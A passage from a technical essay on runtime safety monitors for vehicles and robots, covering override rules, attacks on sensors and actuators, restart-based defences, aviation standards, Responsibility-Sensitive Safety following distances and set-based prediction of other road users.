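Comparing predicted with measured motion doesn't solve this during ordinary driving either. A car braking at 2 m/s² slows at the same rate on the dry road and the wet one. The difference appears only when the commanded braking exceeds 3 m/s², which may first happen in an emergency. Either the monitor has to assume poor grip unless it has separate evidence of a dry road, or the operator has to test the brakes hard from time to time.

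### Hijacked policies and false measurements

The override rule already covers a hijacked policy, as long as the policy's commands stay within the limits. *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) similarly uses the actuators' limits to bound what an attacker can add to a normal command. If the car's normal command is +1 m/s² and its limits are −6 and +3 m/s², the attacker can add at most 2 m/s² or subtract at most 7 m/s².

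The guarantee fails if the attacker can bypass the switch. An attacker with a second route to the engine, perhaps through a diagnostic port, can keep the throttle open after the monitor has correctly ordered an override.

False sensor data are harder to deal with because the monitor checks the wrong state. Suppose the car is 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and an attacker adds 10 metres to the measured gap. The monitor leaves the policy in control, although the car would hit the wall at 6.3 m/s even if it braked fully at once.

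A monitor can allow for ordinary sensor errors if their maximum size is known. With errors of up to 1 metre and 0.5 m/s, it would require a measured gap of 39.1 metres instead of 36.4. This doesn't work for errors introduced by an attacker, because they have no known maximum.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* examines how many false measurements a monitor can tolerate. It applies its analysis to a mobile phone network in which a learned policy shifts load between cells and some of the monitor's measurements come from users' handsets. The main theorem covers a monitor that intervenes only after the state leaves a chosen trigger region. Without measurement noise, such a monitor stays safe against an attacker who controls q measurement channels if and only if the system is *2q-sparse observable*, meaning that the remaining channels still determine the state after any 2q are removed.

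The car example shows why the number doubles. If the radar reports a gap of 50 metres and the camera reports 30, the monitor can detect that one of them is wrong but not which one. A third gap sensor resolves this. Three gap sensors can tolerate one false sensor because removing any two still leaves one that reveals the gap and, over repeated readings, the speed. Adding a speedometer instead wouldn't help, since both reported gaps may be shrinking at the correct rate.

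A monitor can also keep every state consistent with the measurements, rather than choosing one, and act on the most dangerous, which in the example is 30 metres. This treats the sensors the way the override rule treats the policy. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* proves that this monitor stays safe even without sparse observability, as long as the attacker controls no more channels than the monitor allows for and any noise stays within a known bound. However, the monitor makes unnecessary overrides, and an attacker who controls the camera can trigger them at will.

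The simulated system had six cells in a ring and eight measurement channels, two of which the attacker controlled. A load deviation above 1 counted as unsafe. One monitor picked a single state from those that fitted the measurements, and the attacker could influence which. That monitor never intervened, and the deviation reached 52.9. Another monitor, which acted on the worst state that fitted the measurements, took over at step 13 and held the deviation to 0.58. But a simple least-squares monitor with no special defence also kept the deviation below the unsafe level, at 0.77. The theorem is about what the best attack can achieve, and this attack didn't defeat every simple monitor.

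Trusted sensors greatly increase the number of false channels a system can tolerate. The network tolerated one false handset channel with two trusted measurements and all six with three, because three trusted measurements determined the state on their own. For the car, a single gap sensor that no attacker can reach would be enough.

### Does the backup need more authority than the policy?

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* claims that the backup must be able to issue stronger commands than the policy, because otherwise it couldn't undo what the policy did. The paper doesn't prove this claim, which is false for many plants.

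The car is one counterexample. Suppose its engine can accelerate it at 8 m/s² but its brakes can slow it at only 2 m/s². At 20 m/s, with ten checks a second, the car needs a gap of 110 metres, which is inconvenient but safe. The backup only has to stop the car before the wall, not restore its earlier state, and the monitor can leave enough room for that.

For a more general test, let x be a deviation that evolves as

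x′ = ρx + u,

where the policy's command u lies between −p and p, and the backup's lies between −s and s. If ρ is less than 1, deviations shrink by themselves and the backup can succeed by doing nothing. If ρ is greater than 1, they grow, and the backup can push x back towards zero only while |x| is less than s/(ρ − 1).

Suppose the policy starts at x = 0 and has k steps before the backup acts. It can push the deviation to p(ρᵏ − 1)/(ρ − 1). If the safe range is wide enough to contain this deviation and there are no disturbances, the backup can recover when

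s > p(ρᵏ − 1).

The backup needs more authority than the policy only if deviations more than double before it acts, so a faster monitor can make up for a weaker backup. The paper's two example networks have growth rates of 1.08 and 1.48 per step. In the one-dimensional version, deviations take ten steps to double at the first rate and two at the second.

The claim holds for a large range of check intervals if the override can't switch off the policy's command. If an emergency brake has to work against an engine at full throttle, 3 m/s² of its 6 m/s² only cancels the engine's acceleration, so the car stops no better than on the wet road. A brake weaker than the engine wouldn't stop the car at all.

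The backup must also be strong enough to withstand outside forces. In another simulation in the same paper, attackers created real traffic in one cell without falsifying anything. The backup handled up to two extra sessions per period but failed at five, even though the monitor had accurate load data throughout and switched correctly.

### Lowering the limits on purpose

An engineer can also avoid the need for an override by setting the limits so low that no permitted sequence of commands can cause harm. If ρ = 0.9 in the equation above and x starts at zero, commands between −p and p always keep x between −10p and 10p. Limiting commands to between −0.1 and 0.1 therefore keeps x between −1 and 1.

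Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017), in *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, extend this idea to linear systems with several state variables and commands. They enclose all reachable states in an ellipsoid. To preserve as much performance as possible, they then search for the largest command limits at which the ellipsoid touches the dangerous region without entering it.

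The method was applied to three simulated vehicles driving at 60 km/h, one metre apart. Each vehicle has a controller that uses radar or lidar to keep its distance. A second command arrives by radio and helps the group drive more smoothly, but an attacker can falsify this command.

| Vehicle | Original limit on the radio command | Reduced limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (last) | 1.1 m/s² | 0.17 m/s² |
| 2 | 0.9 m/s² | 0.22 m/s² |
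| 3 (leader) | 1.05 m/s² | 0.17 m/s² |

With the original limits, the attack made the last two vehicles crash. With the reduced limits there was no crash, but the vehicles took longer to reach the desired speed and spacing.

The guarantee depends on the radar-based controller, which keeps returning the vehicles to the right distance and is assumed in the calculation to work properly. Kafash and colleagues note that the reachable set is unbounded if the system is unstable. It is also unbounded for the car on an open road. Low limits can therefore replace an override only where physics or another controller can be trusted to correct the deviation continually.

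### Restarting a hijacked controller

If the policy and the backup run on the same computer, an attacker who takes it over controls both. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, deal with this by restarting the computer before the attacker has time to do physical harm.

After each restart, the computer loads its original software from read-only memory and keeps its network connections closed. The backup controller runs the machine while another program calculates how long an attacker would need to cause harm. The computer then sends the time of the next restart to a separate hardware timer, opens its connections and starts the policy. The timer accepts only one setting per restart, so an attacker who gets in later can't postpone the next restart.

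The calculated time has to satisfy three conditions:

- the machine stays safe until the restart is complete, whatever permitted commands the attacker sends;
- the backup then keeps it safe for a further fixed period;
- at the end of that period, the machine is in a recoverable state.

If no time satisfies them, the backup stays in control and moves the machine further from danger. The method is a version of the override rule whose check interval lasts until the next restart ends.

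Suppose the car is 100 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 m/s. At full throttle it leaves the recoverable set after 1.94 seconds. If a restart takes 0.39 seconds, as Abdi and colleagues measured on their test computer, it has to begin within 1.55 seconds.

The longest safe time between restarts was 1.23 seconds for a small laboratory helicopter and 6,235 seconds, or about an hour and three quarters, for a simulated warehouse heating system. Abdi and colleagues estimated that the main controller would be available 64.3% of the time on the helicopter and 99.9% in the warehouse, so the method suits slow machines better.

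The theorem covers an attacker who regains control the moment the connections open, so its guarantee holds even though the restart leaves the original security hole in place. But it assumes correct sensor readings and actuators that execute their commands. Jamming a GPS receiver, for example, would invalidate the guarantee.

Restarting at fixed intervals without this calculation gives no such guarantee. Abdi and colleagues show that it can raise the probability of damage over some periods, because each restart repeats any dangerous phase that follows start-up.

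### What aviation standards require

The main aviation standard for runtime assurance is F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (ASTM, 2021), offers runtime assurance as an alternative to proving a complex function safe at design time. Its architecture has four trusted components: an input manager that checks the data, a monitor, a switch and a recovery function that acts as the backup. ASTM calls these components "assured", meaning there is enough evidence that each meets an acceptable level of rigour. A safety assessment determines that level.

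Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021), in *ASTM F3269*, explain the reasoning behind a draft of this edition. The trusted components must meet the level that the complex function would have to meet without them. So if a policy failure could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and backup all need the highest level. The backup may perform worse than the policy, but it must work everywhere the policy is allowed to operate.

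For every operating condition, the designer needs a monitor that can detect the danger and a backup that can deal with it. If either falls short in some condition, the designer has to extend it or forbid operation in that condition. Under this rule, before the car's first drive, the engineer would have to either set the braking limit to 3 m/s² or keep the car off wet roads.

The input manager checks whether independent measurements agree with a known model. If the measured gap shrinks by one metre while the wheels indicate two metres of movement, something is wrong. An attacker who adds a constant 10 metres to every gap reading would pass this check.

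An aviation authority still has to accept the evidence. ASTM noted in the 2021 edition that there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's "specific category", in which the requirements depend on a risk assessment of the particular mission. A monitor can help there by enforcing limits on altitude, speed or area.

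### Software agents

A software agent that writes code or sends messages has no maximum acceleration, so the numerical limits would have to be replaced by permissions that specify which files it can change, which accounts it can use and which computers it can contact. An operating system outside the agent's control can enforce these permissions much as a clamp enforces numerical limits. The plant model is harder to replace. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) objects that many of the most serious dangers involve systems such as the human body, which nobody can model or measure precisely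 enough for a strong guarantee. This objection is convincing for open-ended tasks, but less so for an agent whose permissions confine it to a few well-understood programs. Even for that agent, the designer needs an equivalent of braking, which is hard to provide when an action can't be undone, such as sending a message that someone has already read.

### Tests that would establish a limit

To find the policy's maximum, engineers should test the machine where it is strongest, for example with an empty car, a full battery and a downhill slope. They should also send commands far above the clamp's limit and measure what reaches the motor.

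The backup's minimum braking has to be tested under the opposite conditions, such as a full load, worn and hot brakes, and the wettest road on which the car may drive. If 299 independent stops all achieve at least 3 m/s², the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of stops under the same conditions would fall short. Showing that failures are rarer than that requires many more stops or a physical reason why the braking can't be worse.

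Engineers also have to measure the check interval from end to end. They can run a test policy that holds full throttle while the monitor's computer is fully loaded, and measure the time from when the state fails the monitor's test to when the brakes reach full force. Security testers should look for other routes to the actuators and falsify each sensor's readings in turn.

Finally, the engineers can test the complete system by driving the car at a soft barrier with a policy written to hit it. One collision would prove that some assumption is false. A series of successful stops supports the limits only for the conditions tested, and only for their own car, since they can't run this test on the other cars it will meet.

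## When the unknown policy controls another vehicle

As with the car's own policy, the monitor has no model of the driver ahead, only assumed limits on how hard the other car brakes, accelerates and steers. But it can't override that driver as it can the policy. It must therefore allow for the other driver's worst-case behaviour for the whole manoeuvre, not just until the backup takes over from the policy.

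The override rule must therefore also account for the other driver's actions. The policy may keep control only if the backup would still avoid a collision whatever the policy commands before the next check and whatever the other driver does before, during and after the backup's manoeuvre.

The hardest part to guarantee is that a car will stay safe after it stops. A car that has stopped in front of a wall is safe because the wall stays where it is, but on a road another driver can still run into it. A monitor that allowed for everything other cars can physically do would find no recoverable state anywhere in traffic. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by other cars on a motorway. No action can protect it from all of them, and a rule against getting into such situations would stop the car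 from driving on public roads.

Designers therefore have to either guarantee less or assume a milder worst case. Passive safety guarantees only that the car will be at rest if a collision happens. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, aim for "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident. Their worst case includes only acceptable behavior by other road users.

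### How far to stay behind another car

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that turns the legal duty of care into formulas. RSS starts from five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

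The first rule leads to a minimum gap between a rear car at speed v and a front car at speed w:

vρ + Aρ²/2 + (v + Aρ)²/2b − w²/2B.

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Each of the four parameters stands for an assumption:

- ρ is the response time. The rear car starts to brake at most ρ seconds after the gap becomes too small.
- A is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time.
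- b is the weakest braking the rear car will apply afterwards.
- B is the hardest braking the front car will use.

The first three terms equal the gap that the braking formula requires in front of a wall, with ρ in place of δ. The last term is the front car's stopping distance under its hardest braking, so the "wall" is where that car would come to rest.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, A = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². The gap must be at least 43.2 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, 23.9 metres are enough. Gentler braking is easier for a driver following the rear car to respond to, but it requires a gap about 19 metres longer.

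The proof resembles the earlier induction. If the gap is large enough, the rear car may do anything within its limits. Once the gap becomes too small, the car may choose any acceleration up to A for ρ seconds, then must brake at b or harder until the gap is large enough again or it has stopped. The rule doesn't refer to how the policy works, so RSS treats the car's own software as a limits-only monitor would. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that RSS is safe and optimal for motion along the lane, and carried the proof over to Python code.

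The formula's proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car will. If an engineer sets B to 4 and b to 6 m/s², the formula gives a gap of zero, but the rear car would then hit the front car while both were still moving. The rear car needs a gap of 3.9 metres.

When several cars are nearby, the monitor calculates the highest acceleration permitted with respect to each one separately and uses the lowest of these limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this works only because of the rules they chose. If a car also had to speed up when another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

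For two cars driving towards each other in the same lane, RSS assumes that both will brake, and that the one on the wrong side will brake harder. With the numbers above, 4 m/s² for the car in its correct lane and 6 m/s² for the other, they need to be 117 metres apart. No distance would be enough if the oncoming driver might not brake.

### What faster checks can't remove

For the car and the wall, not knowing the policy made almost no difference when the monitor checked often, but information about another driver is useful however fast the monitor is. In the car-following example with b = 6 m/s², shortening the response time from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds reduces the required gap from 23.9 to 11.4 metres. Even an instant response leaves 8.3 metres, because the front car might brake at 8 m/s² while the rear car can count on only 6. Someone who knew that the front driver would never brake harder than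 6 could remove those 8.3 metres as well.

The table shows how the gap depends on the assumed limit B, again for two cars at 20 m/s with ρ = 0.5 seconds and b = 6 m/s². The last column gives the number of five-metre cars that could pass along one lane in an hour if each kept exactly this gap.

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 15.6 m | 3,500 |
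| 8 m/s² | 23.9 m | 2,490 |
| 9 m/s² | 26.7 m | 2,270 |
| no limit | 48.9 m | 1,340 |

With no limit on the front car's braking, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were already stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic can't flow normally under this assumption. They add that the rear car can't know the front car's true braking limit, and that the assumed limit B may be lower than the hardest braking the front car is physically capable of. They want regulators to set B.

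The safety proof fails if the front car can brake harder than the monitor assumes. For example, if the monitor assumes a maximum of 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 9 m/s², the rear car could hit it at up to 5.8 m/s.

### Everywhere another car could be

RSS has a formula for each type of situation. Set-based prediction, which Matthias Althoff and his colleagues in Munich developed, instead computes all the places another road user could occupy in the next few seconds. The planner must then keep the car out of those places.

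In *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, Althoff and Magdici start with a limit *a* on the other car's acceleration in any direction. After *t* seconds, the car lies within a circle of radius *at*²/2, centred on the point it would have reached at constant velocity. With *a* = 8 m/s², the radius is 4 metres after one second and 36 metres after three.

A circle that size is useless on a road because the other car could move sideways by the width of a 3.5-metre lane in less than a second, so every oncoming car would count as blocking both lanes. Althoff and Magdici therefore add further limits. The table shows how some of them shrink the area the car could reach after three seconds, given a speed limit of 20 m/s and drivers who exceed it by up to 20%.

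| Assumptions so far | Distance ahead | Distance to each side |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration up to 8 m/s² | 24–96 m | up to 36 m |
| No reversing | 25–96 m | up to 36 m |
| At most 24 m/s | 25–71 m | up to 36 m |
| Stays within its lane | 25–71 m | the width of the lane |

Only the first line comes purely from physics. Engine power adds another physical limit, because a car cannot accelerate as hard at high speed. The rest comes from traffic law, in this case the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic.

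Koschi and Althoff added to the list the rules that other vehicles must give way where required, drive in the correct direction for their lane and keep a safe distance behind the automated car. An engineer can switch each rule on or off. The proof still holds when a rule is off, because the predicted area only gets bigger.

The software computes one simple area for each group of limits and keeps the part they all share. This is much quicker than computing the exact area, and the shared part still contains every permitted behaviour. Koschi and Althoff tested the software in a BMW 7 Series and report that it is fast enough for 50 new plans per second.

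*Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) assumes the other driver can accelerate at up to 9 m/s² along each axis, then keeps only the movements that obey a no-passing sign and stay on the road. This is more precise than deleting the forbidden areas from the map, which could leave places that the driver can reach only by crossing a forbidden area.

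### Always keeping a way out

The predicted area keeps growing, as it did for the car without an override. Althoff and Magdici therefore plan for two horizons. A long plan, such as overtaking a lorry, relies on what other drivers will probably do. The strict check covers only the first part of this plan and a fail-safe manoeuvre that would follow it and end in a safe state, such as at rest on the hard shoulder or at a safe distance behind another car.

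The car always has one such plan that has passed the check. At each update, the software again predicts the areas other road users may occupy and draws up new plans. If any of these stay clear of all the predicted areas, the car switches to the best one. Otherwise it continues with the old plan, and carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre if no later update finds a new plan that passes. Black-Box Simplex uses its stored command sequence in the same way, but its monitor controlled every vehicle, whereas here the other drivers have not agreed to anything.

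For example, the safety of a left turn can depend heavily on the rules. Suppose the car needs four seconds to cross the oncoming lane, and the nearest oncoming car is 75 metres away, travelling at the speed limit of 15 m/s.

| Assumption about the oncoming driver | Earliest arrival |
|---|---|
| Keeps a steady speed | 5.0 s |
| Accelerates at up to 5 m/s², to at most 18 m/s | 4.2 s |
| Accelerates at up to 5 m/s², to any speed | 3.2 s |

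The car may turn under the second assumption but not under the third. If it has to allow for any speed, it needs a much larger gap, and on a busy road it may have to wait a long time for one.

SPOT, the group's prediction software, stops assuming that a driver obeys a rule as soon as it detects a violation. CommonRoad's *SPOT* states that this ensures that the automated car doesn't cause a collision within the predicted time. But the change can come too late to prevent a collision. If the oncoming driver holds 15 m/s for the first second of the turn and then accelerates hard, the two cars collide after 3.7 seconds. The automated car may already be in the oncoming lane when the software detects the violation, so its passengers could be in a crash that the car didn't cause.

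### Filters that assume the worst of each other

Robots in a group often run their safety filters separately. Each filter has the other robots' positions but not their upcoming commands. Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025), in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, designed a filter for this case that uses one control barrier function for the whole group. Each robot searches for the command closest to its policy's proposal that satisfies the barrier condition under the other robots' worst possible commands.

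If at least one robot finds a command that meets the safety condition whatever the other robots do, the condition holds for the whole group. The guarantee is a bound on the probability that the group leaves its safe set within a given number of steps. It is probabilistic because the motion is partly random and each robot has only a probability distribution over the plant model.

When no robot finds a suitable command, each stays close to a policy that is known to be safe for the group, and the proof requires all of them to do so. The worst-case search for a command would work next to a vehicle whose policy is unknown, as long as the limits on that vehicle's commands are correct. The fallback policy works only among robots that run the same software, so it can't protect a car from a human driver. The robots need this fallback near the edge of the safe set. In a simulation of two robots moving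 a shared load, the search failed mainly when one of them came close to its limit.

In another simulation, separate filters that assumed the worst case performed almost as well as a central filter that coordinated all the commands. A different simulation required two to four robots to stay apart while moving to the same point. Violations became rarer as Lederer and colleagues made the filter more risk-averse, but more frequent as the number of robots increased. They describe the method as limited to small groups, because the calculation grows quickly and every robot needs the state of all the others.

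### Required gaps and real traffic

Recordings of traffic can show whether drivers keep the gap a safety model requires and, separately, whether they stay within the limits it assumes.

*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applied the RSS distances to highD, a set of drone recordings from German motorways. It used a response time of 0.6 seconds, acceleration of up to 5 m/s², and braking of 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. These values roughly reproduce a German rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h, the formula gives about 48 metres and the rule of thumb gives 50.

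At some point, 99,656 pairs of vehicles came closer together than the model allows. This is a count, not a rate, and it includes violations that lasted only an instant, but it is still large for a rule that learner drivers are supposed to follow. Almost none of these encounters on German motorways can have ended in a crash, because the required gap protects against the front car suddenly braking as hard as it can, which rarely happens.

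*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) compared recorded drivers with a three-second rule and found that they kept around 10% less distance than the rule required, on average.

An automated car that keeps the full gap among such drivers will therefore leave more room than they do, and some of them will move into it. The car then has to fall back to restore the gap, and another driver may move in. Under RSS, the automated car isn't to blame for a reckless cut-in, but falling back each time may still delay its passengers.

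The proof assumes that the front car brakes no harder than 8 m/s², but neither study shows how often front cars exceed that limit. Althoff and Magdici came closer to testing this kind of assumption. They checked whether recorded vehicles ever left the area the software had predicted for them, and found no case. The strength of this evidence depends on how many emergencies the recordings include.

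Another approach estimates each driver's limits from their behaviour so far. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024) does this for cars merging into dense traffic, using the accelerations observed up to the present moment. This is more efficient than allowing for everything a car can physically do, but like any limits based only on observation, the estimates can miss emergency braking that a driver has not yet shown and that a safety gap is meant to cover. If the front car has never braked harder than 2 m/s² and the rear car treats that as the limit, a gap of 1.4 metres would appear to be enough at 20 m/s. If the front car then braked at 8 m/s², the rear car could hit it about half a second later.

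### The robot that finds no safe move

In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described what became known as the freezing robot problem. It occurs when a robot in a crowd predicts each person's movement separately and allows for growing uncertainty. After a few seconds, the areas where people might be cover all the space ahead. The robot finds no safe path and stops, although a person would have walked through easily.

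Suppose a robot is driving along a corridor three metres wide, and each person in it may walk at up to 1.5 m/s in any direction. After two seconds, one person could be anywhere within three metres of where they started, so their possible positions block the full width. Stopping doesn't satisfy the strict requirement either, because people can still walk into the robot.

Cars have the same problem, because the monitor has to allow for people hidden around corners or behind parked vehicles. Koschi and Althoff place an imaginary vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian at the edge of the visible area wherever a real one could come out and cross the car's path. *Don't double it* (2026) reports that early methods assumed an endlessly long vehicle emerging at top speed. Such caution can cause deadlock in dense traffic, and can be dangerous because other drivers don't expect it.

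Trautman and Krause proposed predicting the motion of the robot and the people together, since people make room for one another. This can work well, but safety then depends on the people moving aside. RSS also relies on some cooperation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust their driving, because a car that followed it would block traffic.

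In *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, Koschi and Althoff account for some interaction between vehicles while still covering the worst case. The simplest example is that one vehicle can't drive through another. If a bus is standing in the lane, a car behind it can't suddenly appear in front, so the planner can use the space ahead of the bus.

*Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* uses earlier observations to narrow down what could be behind an obstacle. Suppose a lorry hides ten metres of a side road, and the car has watched both ends of this stretch for three seconds without seeing anything enter or leave. Any vehicle in there has been there the whole time. If it can accelerate at no more than 5 m/s², it can't be moving faster than 10 m/s, even if it has just used the full ten metres to gain speed. Without the earlier observations, the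 monitor would have to allow for a vehicle that has just arrived at the speed limit or above. The tighter speed bound doesn't reduce safety, so this is the most attractive of the replies, although it helps only with what the car can't see.

The Munich group argues that its method doesn't make the car freeze in practice. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) presents the method as a way to guarantee legal safety in any urban traffic situation. On the Technical University of Munich page *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, Althoff says that the safety module caused no loss of driving performance in simulations based on everyday traffic. This is the developers' own assessment, and the predictions involved assume that other drivers largely obey the law. It doesn't show that a car could drive equally well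 while allowing for everything other drivers could physically do.

### Physically possible and reasonably foreseeable

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, sets out which assumptions about other road users a safety model for automated vehicles should include, such as how hard a car ahead might brake. The assumptions have to cover *reasonably foreseeable* behaviour, which is less than everything physically possible. The standard doesn't set numerical values for them.

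A guarantee based on foreseeable limits rules out a collision as long as nobody else exceeds those limits. Engineers could enforce the corresponding condition on the car's own policy with a clamp or a weaker motor, but they can't limit how hard another driver brakes. So although the override rule still works if an attacker takes over the car's own policy, an attacker driving the car in front can defeat RSS by braking harder than B.

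The two kinds of guarantee also establish different things. If the front car brakes at 9 m/s² and the assumed limit was 8, the rear car's monitor has done everything its specification required, and a court might agree, but the rear car could still crash, which is what its passenger cares about. Koschi and Althoff concede that some people will object to restricting other drivers' behaviour in this way, but reply that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than none. That is a good argument against driving on probabilities alone, but a weaker one for telling the public that a car is "provably safe".

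The conditional guarantee is still useful. If every driver kept to the limits and responded as RSS requires, there would be no collisions in the situations the model covers. If a crash does happen, investigators can use the condition to decide whose behaviour to examine. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2021 German law that requires automated vehicles to have a system for avoiding and reducing damage, with special rules for cases where some damage is unavoidable. Applying the law requires deciding whether a collision could have been avoided, which depends on what the car should have expected of the other driver.

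UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, contains an explicit model for one such case. If a slower car cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision when the time to collision is greater than

v/12 + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in m/s. The first part allows for braking at 6 m/s² and the second for a delay. If the automated car is travelling at 20 m/s and the other at 10, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres. The rule applies only if the car that cuts in keeps its speed. With ρ = 0.5 seconds and b = 6 m/s², RSS would require 42.6 metres for the same two speeds, because it allows for the front car braking at 8 m/s². So the UN rule is no substitute for a safe following distance. It marks the point beyond which the regulation no longer demands that the automated car avoid the crash.

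### What would settle the limits

Researchers could choose B using much better evidence than they have now. They would need recordings of how hard front cars brake in real emergencies, separately for dry and wet roads and for different types of vehicle. They would also need the total time the recorded cars spent with another vehicle behind them, to turn a count of braking events into a rate.

Measuring how often rare events happen takes a lot of data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if an event has a small probability p per hour, there's at least a 13% chance of not seeing it in 1/p hours; the actual chance is about 37%. To be 95% confident that front cars exceed a limit less than once in a million hours, researchers would need about three million independent hours without a case. Drone recordings of short stretches of motorway are unlikely to supply that much data, but data recorders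 in ordinary cars could, and they would also capture the moments just before a crash.

The next step would be to replay each recorded emergency with a simulated car behind, once for every candidate value of B, and record how often and at what speed it crashes. Recordings of ordinary traffic would show how much each value delays traffic and how much road space it takes up. Raising B from 8 to 9 m/s² adds 2.8 metres to the gap at 20 m/s. Few people would object to that if it prevented many crashes. If it prevented almost none, regulators could choose the lower value and disclose the remaining risk.

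A replay leaves out how drivers react to the automated car itself. They may cut in more often when it leaves a large gap, or brake because it has done something odd. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly argue that a simulator that predicts the accident rate correctly for one driving policy can be wrong for the next, because the new policy may confuse people in a way that nobody has modelled. The final values would therefore have to come from trials on real roads, and would need rechecking whenever the car's policy changed noticeably. The limits-only proof had made such rechecking unnecessary for the car's own policy.
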